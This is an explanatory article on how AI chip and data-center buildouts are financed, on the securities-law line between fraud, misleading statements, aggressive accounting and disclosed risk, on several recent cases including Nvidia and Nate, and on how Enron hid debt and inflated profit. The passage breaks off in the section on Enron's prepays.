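# Enron, the dot-com bubble and AI company financing: fraud, misleading accounts or disclosed risk

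## The companies, the money and the accounts they publish

Companies that train and sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large numbers of specialized chips. They keep the chips in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with heavy power supplies and cooling. They pay for the chips and data centers with profits from older businesses, money from shareholders, loans, long leases and, in some cases, money from their suppliers. Since 2025, investors and journalists have argued over how much of this financing readers can see in the published accounts. Are AI companies deceiving investors, or are they disclosing large risks to them?

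Critics usually compare AI company financing to Enron or the dot-com bubble. Those who cite Enron allege that AI companies hide debts in separate entities and report profits that do not exist, as the US energy company did before it went bankrupt in 2001. Those who cite the dot-com bubble allege that investors and suppliers are putting too much money into real businesses, as they did in the late 1990s with internet and telecom companies, some of which also lied. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the comparison to Enron in a 2025 memo to analysts.

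### Who pays whom

Six groups pass most of the money among themselves.

| Group | What it does | Whom it pays | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Develop leading AI models and sell access to them | Hyperscalers and neoclouds, for computing | Subscribers and business customers; investors who buy shares |
| Hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle | Run the largest cloud and data center businesses | Chip makers; construction companies; data center owners, for rent | Customers who rent computing, including AI labs; older businesses such as advertising and software; bond investors |
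| Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda | Borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out | Chip makers; data center owners; lenders, for interest | AI labs, hyperscalers and other renters; lenders |
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom | Design AI chips | The factories that make the chips | Hyperscalers and neoclouds |
| Data center owners: developers, property companies and infrastructure funds | Put up the buildings and lease them out | Construction companies; lenders | Tenants; lenders; fund investors |
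| Lenders: banks, bond investors and private credit funds | Advance money to the others | Borrowers | Interest and repayments |

The Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a typical campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion and uses as much electricity as 170,000 US households. Around two-thirds of the money goes to chips, servers and networking, and the rest to the building and its power supply.

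Who borrows depends on whom lenders trust. In an earlier draft of the same paper, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, which is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. A lender would hesitate to finance a multibillion-dollar building on an unrated company's promise to pay rent, but will readily finance it if Microsoft or Amazon signs a long lease, because those companies have strong ratings and the rent looks safe for many years. So the labs mostly get their computing through the hyperscalers, whose credit makes the buildings easier to finance.

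Neoclouds have had to borrow with less financial backing. Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that startups financing data centers had often paid interest of up to 15 percent, while a company such as Microsoft might pay 6 to 9 percent. CoreWeave had by then bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for about $7.5 billion. Lambda borrowed to buy its chips and used them as collateral. Lenders charge less when a financially strong company backs the borrower, and Nvidia has backed some of its own customers by investing in them.

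A growing part of the lending comes from private credit funds, which raise money from institutions such as insurers and lend it to companies outside the banks and the bond market. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' extra computing needs would require roughly $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, with more than half coming from outside capital, including about $800 billion from private credit.

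### How to read the accounts

Outsiders follow these payments mainly through financial statements. US public companies must prepare them under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces these rules.

A company's accounts contain three main statements. The income statement shows its revenue, costs and profit (revenue minus costs) over a period, such as a quarter. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets) and what it owes (liabilities) on a single day, and the difference is the shareholders' equity. The cash flow statement shows the money that actually came in and went out under three headings: operations, investment in things such as buildings and chips, and financing, which means dealings with lenders and shareholders.

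Suppose a small software firm sells a $100 license on December 20 and gives the customer until February to pay. The firm has delivered the software, so it records $100 of revenue in December. The extra copy cost nothing to supply, so profit for the year rises by $100, leaving tax aside. On the December 31 balance sheet, the firm lists an asset called a receivable, its $100 claim on the customer. In the cash flow statement, it starts from the $100 of profit, subtracts the $100 it has not yet collected, and reports no cash from the sale.

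When the customer pays in February, the receivable turns into cash and operating cash flow rises by $100, with no new profit. If the customer goes bankrupt instead, the firm must take a loss on a sale it has already reported. GAAP requires the firm to estimate such losses in advance, but the estimate is a judgment. Analysts compare profit with operating cash flow because a company whose profits keep growing while its operating cash flow does not may be selling to customers who cannot pay.

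Buying equipment has the opposite effect. A company that buys a $100 chip pays the cash at once, but it records the chip as an asset and spreads the cost on its income statement over the years it expects to use the chip. It can therefore report a healthy profit in a year when it spends far more cash than it takes in. This spending is called capital expenditure, or capex, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

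Companies also own all or part of other companies, which complicates their accounts. Consolidation means including another entity's assets, debts, revenue and costs in a company's own accounts. Suppose a separate company owns a $100 data center, funded by an $80 loan and $20 from shareholders, $4 of which came from the technology company that will use the building. If the technology company consolidates the entity, its balance sheet includes the whole $100 building and all $80 of debt, with a separate line for the other shareholders' $16. If it does not, its balance sheet shows a $4 investment, plus whatever it owes in rent, and the $80 loan appears only in the entity's own accounts. GAAP broadly requires companies to consolidate entities they control, but deciding who controls a jointly owned data center can take considerable judgment.

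The explanatory notes attached to a company's financial statements often matter as much as the statements. In them, the company describes the accounting methods it chose, the leases it has signed, and guarantees and other promises it does not have to record as liabilities.

Public companies file annual reports with the SEC on Form 10-K and shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Management writes both. An auditor, an independent accounting firm that the company hires, tests the annual figures against evidence and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under GAAP. The auditor does only a lighter review of the quarterly figures. Auditors do not judge whether the business plan is wise, so a company can pass its audit and still be building data centers that nobody will need. Companies with no publicly traded shares or bonds, including many data center owners, generally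 file neither report.

### From operating cash to borrowed money

The large technology companies now driving AI investment had long carried much less debt than other US companies, because their operations brought in enough cash to pay for growth, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

The five hyperscalers' combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and projections put it above $800 billion for 2026. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, leaving them as a group with negative free cash flow. They would have to cover the shortfall, and any dividends, from savings or outside funding.

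Much of it has come from bonds, which are loans that a company divides up and sells to investors. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and most of the bonds run for more than five years. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a forecast of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five companies in 2026, but doesn't name the forecaster. Even the low end would be about double the 2025 level.

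Officials have become more concerned as borrowing has grown. *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that in February 2026, when Google issued a 100-year bond, staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, were still more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt. By November the Fed had added a section on data center borrowing to its Financial Stability Report, which had no such section in its previous five editions. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It puts such debt at about 31 percent of the year's bond issuance by nonfinancial companies with strong credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

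The Fed's $680 billion figure covers borrowers and kinds of debt that the hyperscalers' bond totals don't, but, as EconoTimes explains, it leaves out some private placements, which are sales of debt to a few large investors. Loans from private credit funds are even harder to count. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding loans to AI companies exceed $200 billion, up from close to zero when their data begin, and make up almost 8 percent of all private credit lending. Their category also includes "big data" and cloud companies, so the estimate probably overstates lending for AI alone.

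EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) summarizes a November study of ten large technology companies by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the data center builders among them took on about $30 billion of new debt per quarter after repayments, compared with about $3 billion per quarter from 2012 to 2018. The chip makers repaid slightly more than they borrowed, since their operations brought in nearly twice what they invested.

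The same study contains the best evidence that the debt is still manageable. Across the ten companies, debt fell from nearly 30 percent of assets in 2023 to roughly 25 percent in early 2026, while it stayed near 34 percent at other public companies. But this average combines the builders, which need loans, with chip makers, which don't. The economists also left out commitments that are not yet debts, such as leases that have not begun.

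### Why a bubble needs no lie

A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise well above what the assets' future cash can support. Suppose a data center will bring in $10 a year in rent for ten years and then be worthless. It cannot be worth more than $100. If everyone in the market sincerely expects it to bring in $25 a year, a buyer may well pay $200. The seller reports a real gain, the buyer records the asset at its $200 cost, and both companies' auditors correctly approve the accounts. The error is in the rent forecast, and it may not show up in the accounts until the rent falls short. If the buyer borrowed $150 of the price, part of the loss then falls on the lender.

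A high price alone does not prove that there is a bubble, because nobody can observe future cash, and people reading the same accounts can disagree about it. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies about the same as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate compared with 6.1. Lenders seem to have seen AI as an ordinary risk, while share prices implied extraordinary returns. The economists infer that either lenders are underestimating the danger or shareholders are overestimating the cash to come. But the two prices can also be consistent, because a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest, while shareholders keep everything above that. A company with an average chance of failing and a small chance of enormous success could reasonably have both an ordinary interest rate and a very high share price.

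## What the law counts as fraud

A bubble can form without fraud, which requires somebody to mislead investors. The main US rule against misleading investors is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It bans false or misleading statements about important facts in the purchase or sale of securities, such as shares and bonds. It applies to private startups as well as listed companies. Investors who lost money can sue under the rule, the SEC can bring civil cases, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal ones.

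### What investors have to prove

The Supreme Court listed the elements of an investor's fraud claim in Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo (2005), which the law firm Proskauer has summarized. A hypothetical company that builds data centers and has just announced a new tenant can show how these elements work.

| Element | What the investor must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | The company said something untrue, or left out a fact that made its words misleading | The company announces a ten-year lease, but the tenant has signed only a nonbinding letter |
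| Materiality | A reasonable investor would have thought the fact important | The lease would bring in half of the company's revenue |
| Knowledge or recklessness | The speaker knew the statement was misleading, or ignored an obvious danger that it was | The finance chief read the letter before approving the announcement |
| Reliance | The statement influenced the investor's decision to trade | A pension fund buys shares because of the announcement |
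| Loss | The deception, and not something else, cost the investor money | The shares fall from $40 to $30 on the day the company admits it has no lease |

The Court's list also includes a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and a public company's statements to shareholders nearly always have one.

Lawyers call knowledge or recklessness "scienter", and it is often the hardest element to prove. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, because courts generally describe recklessness as an extreme departure from normal care, where the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. Since 1995 federal law has required investors to present facts that support a strong inference of scienter, usually before they can demand the company's internal emails. An outsider who has only the published accounts will struggle to do that, even if the company did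 lie.

Proving reliance one by one would be nearly impossible for thousands of shareholders, many of whom never read the announcement. The Supreme Court therefore lets them presume it. In an efficient market the share price reflects public information, including lies, so anyone who bought at that price relied on the lie indirectly. The Court kept this presumption in 2014 in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc*, which SCOTUSblog summarizes. Companies can try to rebut it by showing that the statement never affected the price. Venture capital funds and private lenders can't use this presumption, because no public market sets the price of a private startup's shares. They have to show that they acted on what the startup told them.

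In a crash, investors have a hard time proving that a lie caused their losses. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in Dura that a lower share price could just as well reflect "changed economic circumstances" or news about the industry, The New York Times reported. Suppose the invented company's shares fall 40 percent in a month when every AI company's shares fall 40 percent. The crash may account for most of the loss, so shareholders may recover little for the false announcement. The SEC and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, so they can still bring a case when investors cannot successfully sue.

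### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5 does not require a company to reveal everything investors would like to know. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including high-sulfur fuel oil, in tanks. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulfur in ship fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. The high-sulfur oil typically contained about 3 percent. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41 percent.

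Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie, arguing that an SEC regulation, Item 303, required the company to describe known trends that were likely to affect its revenue, and that breaking the regulation was enough to support a claim under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). It held that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing on a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out something the listener needs. The Court gave the example of a child who admits to having had dessert but doesn't mention eating the whole cake. It did not decide whether Macquarie's own statements were half-truths, and sent the case back to the lower court.

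Suppose a technology company guarantees $10 billion of loans to the owner of an AI data center. If its executives never speak about the data center, an investor who sues over the guarantee faces the same obstacle as Moab. If they tell analysts that outside partners are paying for the building, the statement may be a half-truth even if it is accurate, because the company would have to repay the lenders if the owner could not.

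Companies that leave out required facts can still face legal action. The SEC can enforce Item 303 itself. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue when a company leaves required facts out of a registration statement, the document it files before selling new securities to the public. A company that omits a note required by GAAP has also usually stated that its accounts follow GAAP, and the omission makes that statement false.

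### Why following GAAP is not a complete defense

Accounts that follow GAAP can still mislead people. The leading case is *United States v. Simon* (1969), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the convictions of three accountants who had audited Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Continental's president, Harold Roth, owned about a quarter of it and about a quarter of another company, Valley Commercial. Continental lent money to Valley, and Valley lent it to Roth, who used it to finance his stock trades. By early 1963 Valley owed Continental $3.9 million and could not repay it because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth and his family pledged securities as collateral, and the accountants approved accounts that listed the loan as an asset.

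According to a note in the accounts, marketable securities backed the loan and were worth more than "the net amount receivable". But about 80 percent of those securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value just when Continental needed them. The accountants had calculated the net amount by subtracting about $1 million that Continental owed Valley. They should not have subtracted it, because Valley had passed Continental's promissory notes to two banks, and Continental would have to pay the banks whether or not Valley paid Continental. Valley owed the full $3.9 million, and the securities were worth just under $3 million. The note did not mention Roth's borrowing. Continental mailed its report on February 20, and five days later the securities were worth $395,000.

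Eight prominent accountants testified for the defense that, apart from the $1 million error, the note was consistent with GAAP. The trial judge told the jury that such evidence could be "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive" proof of good faith, and that the test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position. The jury convicted the three accountants. The judge fined one of them $7,000 and the other two $5,000 each, and sent nobody to prison. None of them had made any money from the false accounts. According to the government, they wanted to hide their own and their predecessors' failure to act on the loans in earlier years. The appeals court agreed with the judge's instructions and held that prosecutors did not need to show a wicked motive, since they had proved that the accountants certified a statement they knew was false.

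This precedent has limits. The court accepted that auditors do not ordinarily have to trace what an affiliated company does with a loan, but these auditors had a duty to speak because they knew the president was draining the company. The defense experts also relied on professional judgment and could not point to a specific rule that allowed the omissions. A company that follows a detailed GAAP rule in keeping a data center's debt off its balance sheet is in a stronger position than Simon was.

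A company's executives could mislead investors when they describe a financing arrangement. Johannesson, a Brattle Group consultant, warns in *A Look At Litigation Risks From Financing The AI Buildout* that AI financing can create gaps between what a company's accounts show and what it stands to lose on a project. Those gaps can affect what managers tell investors, who may later sue over those statements.

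### Four categories

Four categories describe AI financing better than the two, fraudulent or innocent, that lawsuits and press coverage often use. For example, the software firm discussed earlier, which sells on credit, reports a higher profit when it predicts fewer unpaid bills.

| Category | Meaning | The software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A materially false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, on which investors rely | The finance chief has a memo predicting that 30 percent of customers will not pay, and publishes an estimate of 2 percent |
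| Misleading without proven intent | A materially false or misleading statement, but nobody has proved that the speaker knew or was reckless | The firm publishes 2 percent because the memo never reached the finance chief |
| Aggressive but permitted | Choices inside the accounting rules that consistently make results look better than likely alternatives would | The evidence supports anything from 2 to 6 percent, and the firm chooses 2 percent every year and says so |
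| Clearly disclosed and risky | The statements are fair and complete, and investors could still lose a great deal | The firm estimates 5 percent and reports that half of its sales went to one unprofitable startup |

The first question is whether the company's statements, taken together, would give a reasonable investor a wrong idea about something material. If they would, the case is fraud if someone can prove that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and otherwise it is misleading without proven intent. If they would not, the next question is whether the good results depend on the company's choice among permitted methods. The firm that picks 2 percent would report less profit if it picked 4, so its accounting is aggressive. The firm with one unprofitable customer has made no flattering choice that an analyst could undo, and its danger is in the business itself.

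The line between aggressive and misleading accounting is the hardest to draw. One practical test is whether a reader could redo the calculation with a less flattering assumption. An analyst can do this quickly if the firm publishes its estimate and the total that customers owe. If it publishes neither, a reader cannot tell that the profit depends on an optimistic estimate. Clear disclosure is also a matter of degree, because companies can put a fact in a part of a filing where few readers will find it.

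The categories apply to individual statements, so one company can belong in several at once. A case can also change category as evidence comes out. Juries convicted Enron's top executives of fraud only years after the company collapsed. The category of misleading statements without proven intent therefore includes honest mistakes and frauds that nobody has yet proved.

### Five cases

Nvidia is the best-documented test case. Its revenue from gaming chips was 52 percent higher than a year earlier in one quarter of 2017 and 25 percent higher in the next. Many buyers were using the chips for cryptomining, earning digital currency by running computers that verify its transactions. Demand for mining chips depends on volatile cryptocurrency prices, and the price of one such currency, ether, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. Nvidia's salespeople, particularly in China, reported that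 miners were driving sales, and staff estimates supported their reports.

In its 10-Qs for those quarters, Nvidia did not mention mining as a cause of the growth in gaming revenue, but it did mention mining as a significant part of sales in another line, which included chips it had designed for miners. The SEC found that this combination gave investors the false impression that mining had little effect on gaming (*In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation*, 2022). This fits the Supreme Court's later description of a half-truth.

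The SEC charged Nvidia with violations that require only negligence. The company paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not accuse Nvidia of inventing sales. Customers had paid for the chips, but investors could not tell how long such customers would keep buying. Investors face the same uncertainty with any AI supplier whose customers depend on borrowed money or on money from the supplier itself.

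Shareholders had already sued in December 2018, accusing Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of misleading them about where the demand came from. Unlike the SEC, they had to prove scienter. In March 2026 a federal judge let them proceed as a group, ruling that Nvidia had failed to rebut the presumption of reliance (Bloomberg Law, *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit*, 2026). In late November Nvidia agreed to pay $290 million, more than fifty times the SEC's penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit*, reports that insurers will pay most of it, that Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and that a judge will hold a preliminary approval hearing on February 4, 2027.

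The settlement suggests that avoiding a trial was worth a lot, but it ends the case without a ruling on what Huang or others knew. On the evidence so far, Nvidia's disclosures count as misleading without proven intent, though the finding that they were misleading comes from a settled order that no court tested.

The other four cases opened with accusations between April 2025 and January 2026, and the opening filings and news reports did not prove them.

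CoreWeave shareholders filed a proposed class action in federal court in New Jersey in January 2026. They allege that the company overstated how much computing it could deliver and played down its dependence on a single outside developer for data center space. In November 2025 CoreWeave had cut its revenue forecast because a developer was running late, and its shares fell about 16 percent the next day. The delay and the lower forecast are public record, but to win, shareholders would have to prove that executives knew about the problem, or recklessly ignored it, when they made their earlier statements. US law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. If CoreWeave's warnings were fair and specific, this is a case of clearly disclosed risk.

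Oracle bondholders, led by an Ohio carpenters' pension fund, sued in New York state court in the same month. They had bought some of the $18 billion of bonds that Oracle sold in September 2025. About seven weeks after the sale, investors learned that banks were arranging another $38 billion of loans for data centers that Oracle would use to serve OpenAI, and the price of the bonds fell. Oracle had said in the offering documents that it might need to borrow more. The fund alleges that Oracle already planned to do so, which would make that disclosure a half-truth.

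The bondholders' suit relies on the Securities Act of 1933, which can make a company liable for misleading offering documents even if nobody meant to mislead. That makes the suit easier to win than one under Rule 10b-5, but even a complete victory would show only that the documents were misleading, not that there was fraud.

**Nate** was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it used AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million on this claim while the software completed effectively no purchases by itself. According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. If the allegations are true, this is plainly fraud, because Saniger knowingly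 made false statements about what the app could already do to people deciding whether to invest.

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI tools for making apps and counted Microsoft among its backers, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency after a lender seized most of its cash. Bloomberg reported that the company had given lenders a figure of about $220 million for its 2024 revenue, and that a later review put the number near $55 million. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts over several years. VerSe denied any wrongdoing. If the bills were not for real goods or services, this was round-tripping, in which companies exchange money with no business purpose so that one or both can report revenue.

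A gap of $165 million is material by any standard. But the larger figure was partly a forecast, and a forecast can be badly wrong without being a lie. Whether Builder.ai's conduct counts as fraud depends on what its executives knew when they gave lenders that figure, and on whether the services it and VerSe billed for were real.

### What the SEC is examining

Nate and Builder.ai sold apps, so neither case addresses how AI companies pay for chips and data centers. The allegations against Nate are an example of what regulators call "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI does. Donohue (2026), a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, wrote that the SEC still treats AI washing and other AI-linked misstatements as classic enforcement targets. SEC staff had also been sending companies questions about the AI passages in their filings.

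The SEC applies its general disclosure rules to AI. In December 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected an advisory committee's preliminary proposal for more specific AI reporting, arguing that companies already have to report anything material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025).

In May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference that AI data center deals were prompting a rash of accounting questions to the agency's staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). She said clear disclosure was more important because companies have to weigh several factors to decide whether to report these investments in their own accounts. A company that describes its deal fully to the SEC and follows the answer has good evidence that it did not intend to deceive,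 and asking the question is not a sign of guilt.

By the start of November the enforcement division was involved too. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reported on October 30 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures while investors worried about a bubble that circular deals may have fueled. In these deals, a supplier gives a customer money that comes back to it as sales. David Woodcock, the enforcement director since May, told Prentice that the agency's "principal concern" was accurate disclosure of material information, and that if companies do not provide it, "enforcement will be present". PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) also connected the scrutiny with infrastructure spending and circular financing.

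It is less certain that the SEC is pursuing the financing deals themselves. Woodcock's quoted remarks are about disclosure in general, and Prentice makes the link to circular deals when describing investors' worries. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* describes the enforcement chief's targets differently, as scams that use AI to dupe people on social media and companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. The reports show that the SEC is reading what AI companies tell investors, but not that it suspects any particular company of hiding debt or inventing sales.

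Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* describes a lawyer's requests, on behalf of an unnamed client, for records held by the SEC's chief accountant and its corporate filings division. The requests refer to a new company that the investment firm Blackstone announced in May 2026. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent questions about the data center financing boom to Blackstone and three other large investors. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential until it brings a case, so the lack of a public case against a company does not mean the agency has cleared it.

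## How Enron deceived its investors

Enron was a Houston company that began with gas pipelines and grew into a large trader of gas and electricity. Fortune ranked it seventh among US corporations by 2000 revenue, according to *Enron* (Anderson 2002), a chronology written for Congress. Its newer businesses, such as power plants and broadband, cost a great deal before they brought in any cash. Borrowing openly for them would have endangered the credit rating that Enron's trading partners relied on, and selling new shares would have lowered its profit per share. To avoid both outcomes, Enron's managers overstated its profit and understated its debt.

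Much of what is known about how Enron deceived its investors comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by three Enron directors. Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee when it recommended some of the deals under investigation, so he left judgments about the board to the other two. The directors' lawyers interviewed more than 65 people but could not compel anyone to talk, and the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, answered almost none of their questions. Investigators for the Senate and the bankruptcy court later uncovered much of the rest.

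### Booking future profit at once

Suppose a company signs a contract to supply gas for ten years and expects to make $10 a year on it. Under ordinary accounting, it reports $10 of profit each year as it delivers the gas. Under mark-to-market accounting, it estimates what the whole contract is worth today, perhaps $70 because money received later is worth less, and reports that $70 as profit in the year it signs.

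Mark-to-market accounting suits things with a visible market price, such as listed shares, and SEC staff let Enron use it for gas contracts from 1992. It works badly when a contract extends beyond the period for which gas is traded, because the reported profit then depends on the company's own forecasts. It also records a contract's expected profit at signing, which leaves little for later years, so the company has to keep signing bigger contracts to show growth.

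Enron reported profits to shareholders from 1996 through 2000. *Written Testimony of Philip C. Cook* (Cook, 2003), given to the Senate on behalf of the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, states that Enron's tax returns for those years showed net operating losses of nearly $5 billion. The two differed because much of Enron's mark-to-market profit did not count as taxable income and because it deducted the cost of employees' stock options.

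Enron sometimes sold assets to book future income sooner. In 1999 it owned 65 percent of a company that was building a power plant at Cuiaba in Brazil, and it struggled to find a buyer for part of its stake because construction was going badly. In September, LJM1, a partnership that Fastow ran, bought 13 percent of the company for $11.3 million. Because of the sale, Enron changed how it accounted for a related gas contract and reported $65 million of mark-to-market income on it over two quarters. Enron bought the 13 percent back in August 2001 for $14.4 million.

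Enron did something similar with the annual fee it received for managing JEDI, an investment partnership. In March 1998 Enron rewrote the agreement to call 80 percent of the fee a "required payment", and immediately reported $25.7 million of income for payments due through June 2003. The amount JEDI owed did not change. Powers and colleagues doubted that Enron could count income from management work it had not yet done.

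### Chewco and the 3 percent rule

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate legal entity set up for one task, such as owning a power plant and borrowing against it. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave an SPV's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPV, had put in at least 3 percent of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout. An SPV could therefore buy a $100 plant with $97 of loans and $3 from an outsider, and the company behind it could guarantee the loans without including them in its own accounts.

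Enron failed even this easy test. In 1993 it had set up JEDI with CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund. Because the two shared control, Enron did not consolidate JEDI. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its stake for $383 million, and Enron needed a new partner by the end of the year. Fastow's subordinate Michael Kopper set up an SPV called Chewco to buy the stake.

Nearly all of Chewco's money was borrowed. Barclays, a British bank, lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI itself advanced $132 million. That left about $11.5 million, or 3 percent, for the independent owner to provide. Kopper and his domestic partner put in $125,000. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million under documents that let the bank call it a loan and Enron call it equity, an arrangement that was not unusual then. But Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI provided it.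 More than half of the supposedly independent money was therefore not at risk.

Because Chewco failed the test, JEDI failed it too, and Enron should have consolidated both from November 1997. It did so only on November 8, 2001, in the restatement it filed in its *Form 8-K* (2001). Consolidating them added $711 million to Enron's debt for 1997 and between $561 million and $685 million for each of the next three years, and removed $396 million of profit over the four years.

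JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares, and Enron counted part of any rise in their price as its own income. It recorded $126 million this way in the first quarter of 2000, although GAAP generally bars companies from reporting gains on their own shares. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left its $90 million portion of the loss out of its accounts.

### The Raptors: a hedge with its own shares

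Enron owned stakes in other companies, many of them young technology firms, and reported every change in their value as profit or loss. By late 1999 it had made large gains and wanted to protect them. A company normally hedges by paying an outside party to bear any loss. Enron's stakes were too large and hard to sell for that to be practical, so in 2000 it created four SPVs, called the Raptors, to act as the outside party.

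In a simplified example, a company owns a $100 stake in a startup. The company gives an SPV ten of its own shares, which trade at $10 each. Because the SPV may not sell the shares for three years, the company values them at $65, and the SPV signs an IOU for that amount. A friendly fund adds $3 in cash to satisfy the 3 percent rule. At market prices the SPV now holds $103 and owes $65, leaving $38 to cover losses. The SPV promises to pay the company for any fall in the value of the startup stake.

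| | At the start | The startup falls | The startup and the company's shares both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the startup stake | $100 | $70 | $60 |
| Company's own share price | $10 | $10 | $7 |
| What the SPV holds | $103 | $103 | $73 |
| What the SPV owes (IOU plus the startup's losses) | $65 | $95 | $105 |
| Surplus or shortfall | $38 | $8 | –$32 |

If only the startup loses value, the company loses $30 on its stake, records a $30 gain on the SPV's promise, and reports no loss. If the company's own shares fall too, the SPV cannot pay $32 of what it owes, and the company has to report that loss. A real hedge would have paid the company $40 of someone else's money. The SPV could pay only with the company's own shares, and it ran short of them when the company most needed the protection.

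Enron had tried this in 1999 on a single stock, the internet provider Rhythms NetConnections, with LJM1 as the friendly fund. For the Raptors it used a second Fastow partnership, LJM2. The first Raptor received $30 million from LJM2, along with Enron stock and stock contracts worth about $537 million, recorded at a discount of about 35 percent. Enron calculated that this Raptor could absorb $217 million of losses.

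Under an unwritten understanding, the Raptor would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41 million. To supply the money, Enron paid the Raptor $41 million for an option that would pay off if Enron's own shares fell sharply, and the Raptor passed the money to LJM2. LJM2 had recovered its $30 million investment and made $11 million more before the first hedge began, so it had little at stake in what happened next.

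Fastow signed the hedges for the Raptor, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, signed for Enron. They dated the documents August 3, 2000, although the two sides didn't agree on many of the terms until mid-September. Shares of Avici Systems, one of the hedged companies, peaked at $162.50 on August 3 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses, though Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why the two men chose it.

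The third Raptor was weaker still, because it held shares in New Power, the same company it was hedging. When New Power's share price fell from $27 to under $10 within weeks of its stock market debut, the Raptor's debt grew as its assets lost value.

By the end of 2000, two of the four Raptors could not cover their debts to Enron. Enron had all four guarantee one another's debts for 45 days, which let it avoid recording a loss in its year-end accounts. In March 2001 it gave them more than $800 million of contracts for its own stock, which let it report a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million. Enron's shares kept falling, and it closed the Raptors on September 28.

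Over their last five quarters, the Raptors supplied almost $1.1 billion of the $1.5 billion in pre-tax profit that Enron reported, not counting the cost of closing them. In the fourth quarter of 2000, Enron reported a profit of $286 million. Without the Raptors it would have reported a loss of $176 million.

### Bank loans recorded as gas trades

None of these profits brought in cash, and Enron's operating cash flow would have shown this, so Enron increased it with "prepays". In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays today for gas that it will receive later, and the seller counts the money as operating cash flow. Enron made its prepays with banks that had no use for the gas.

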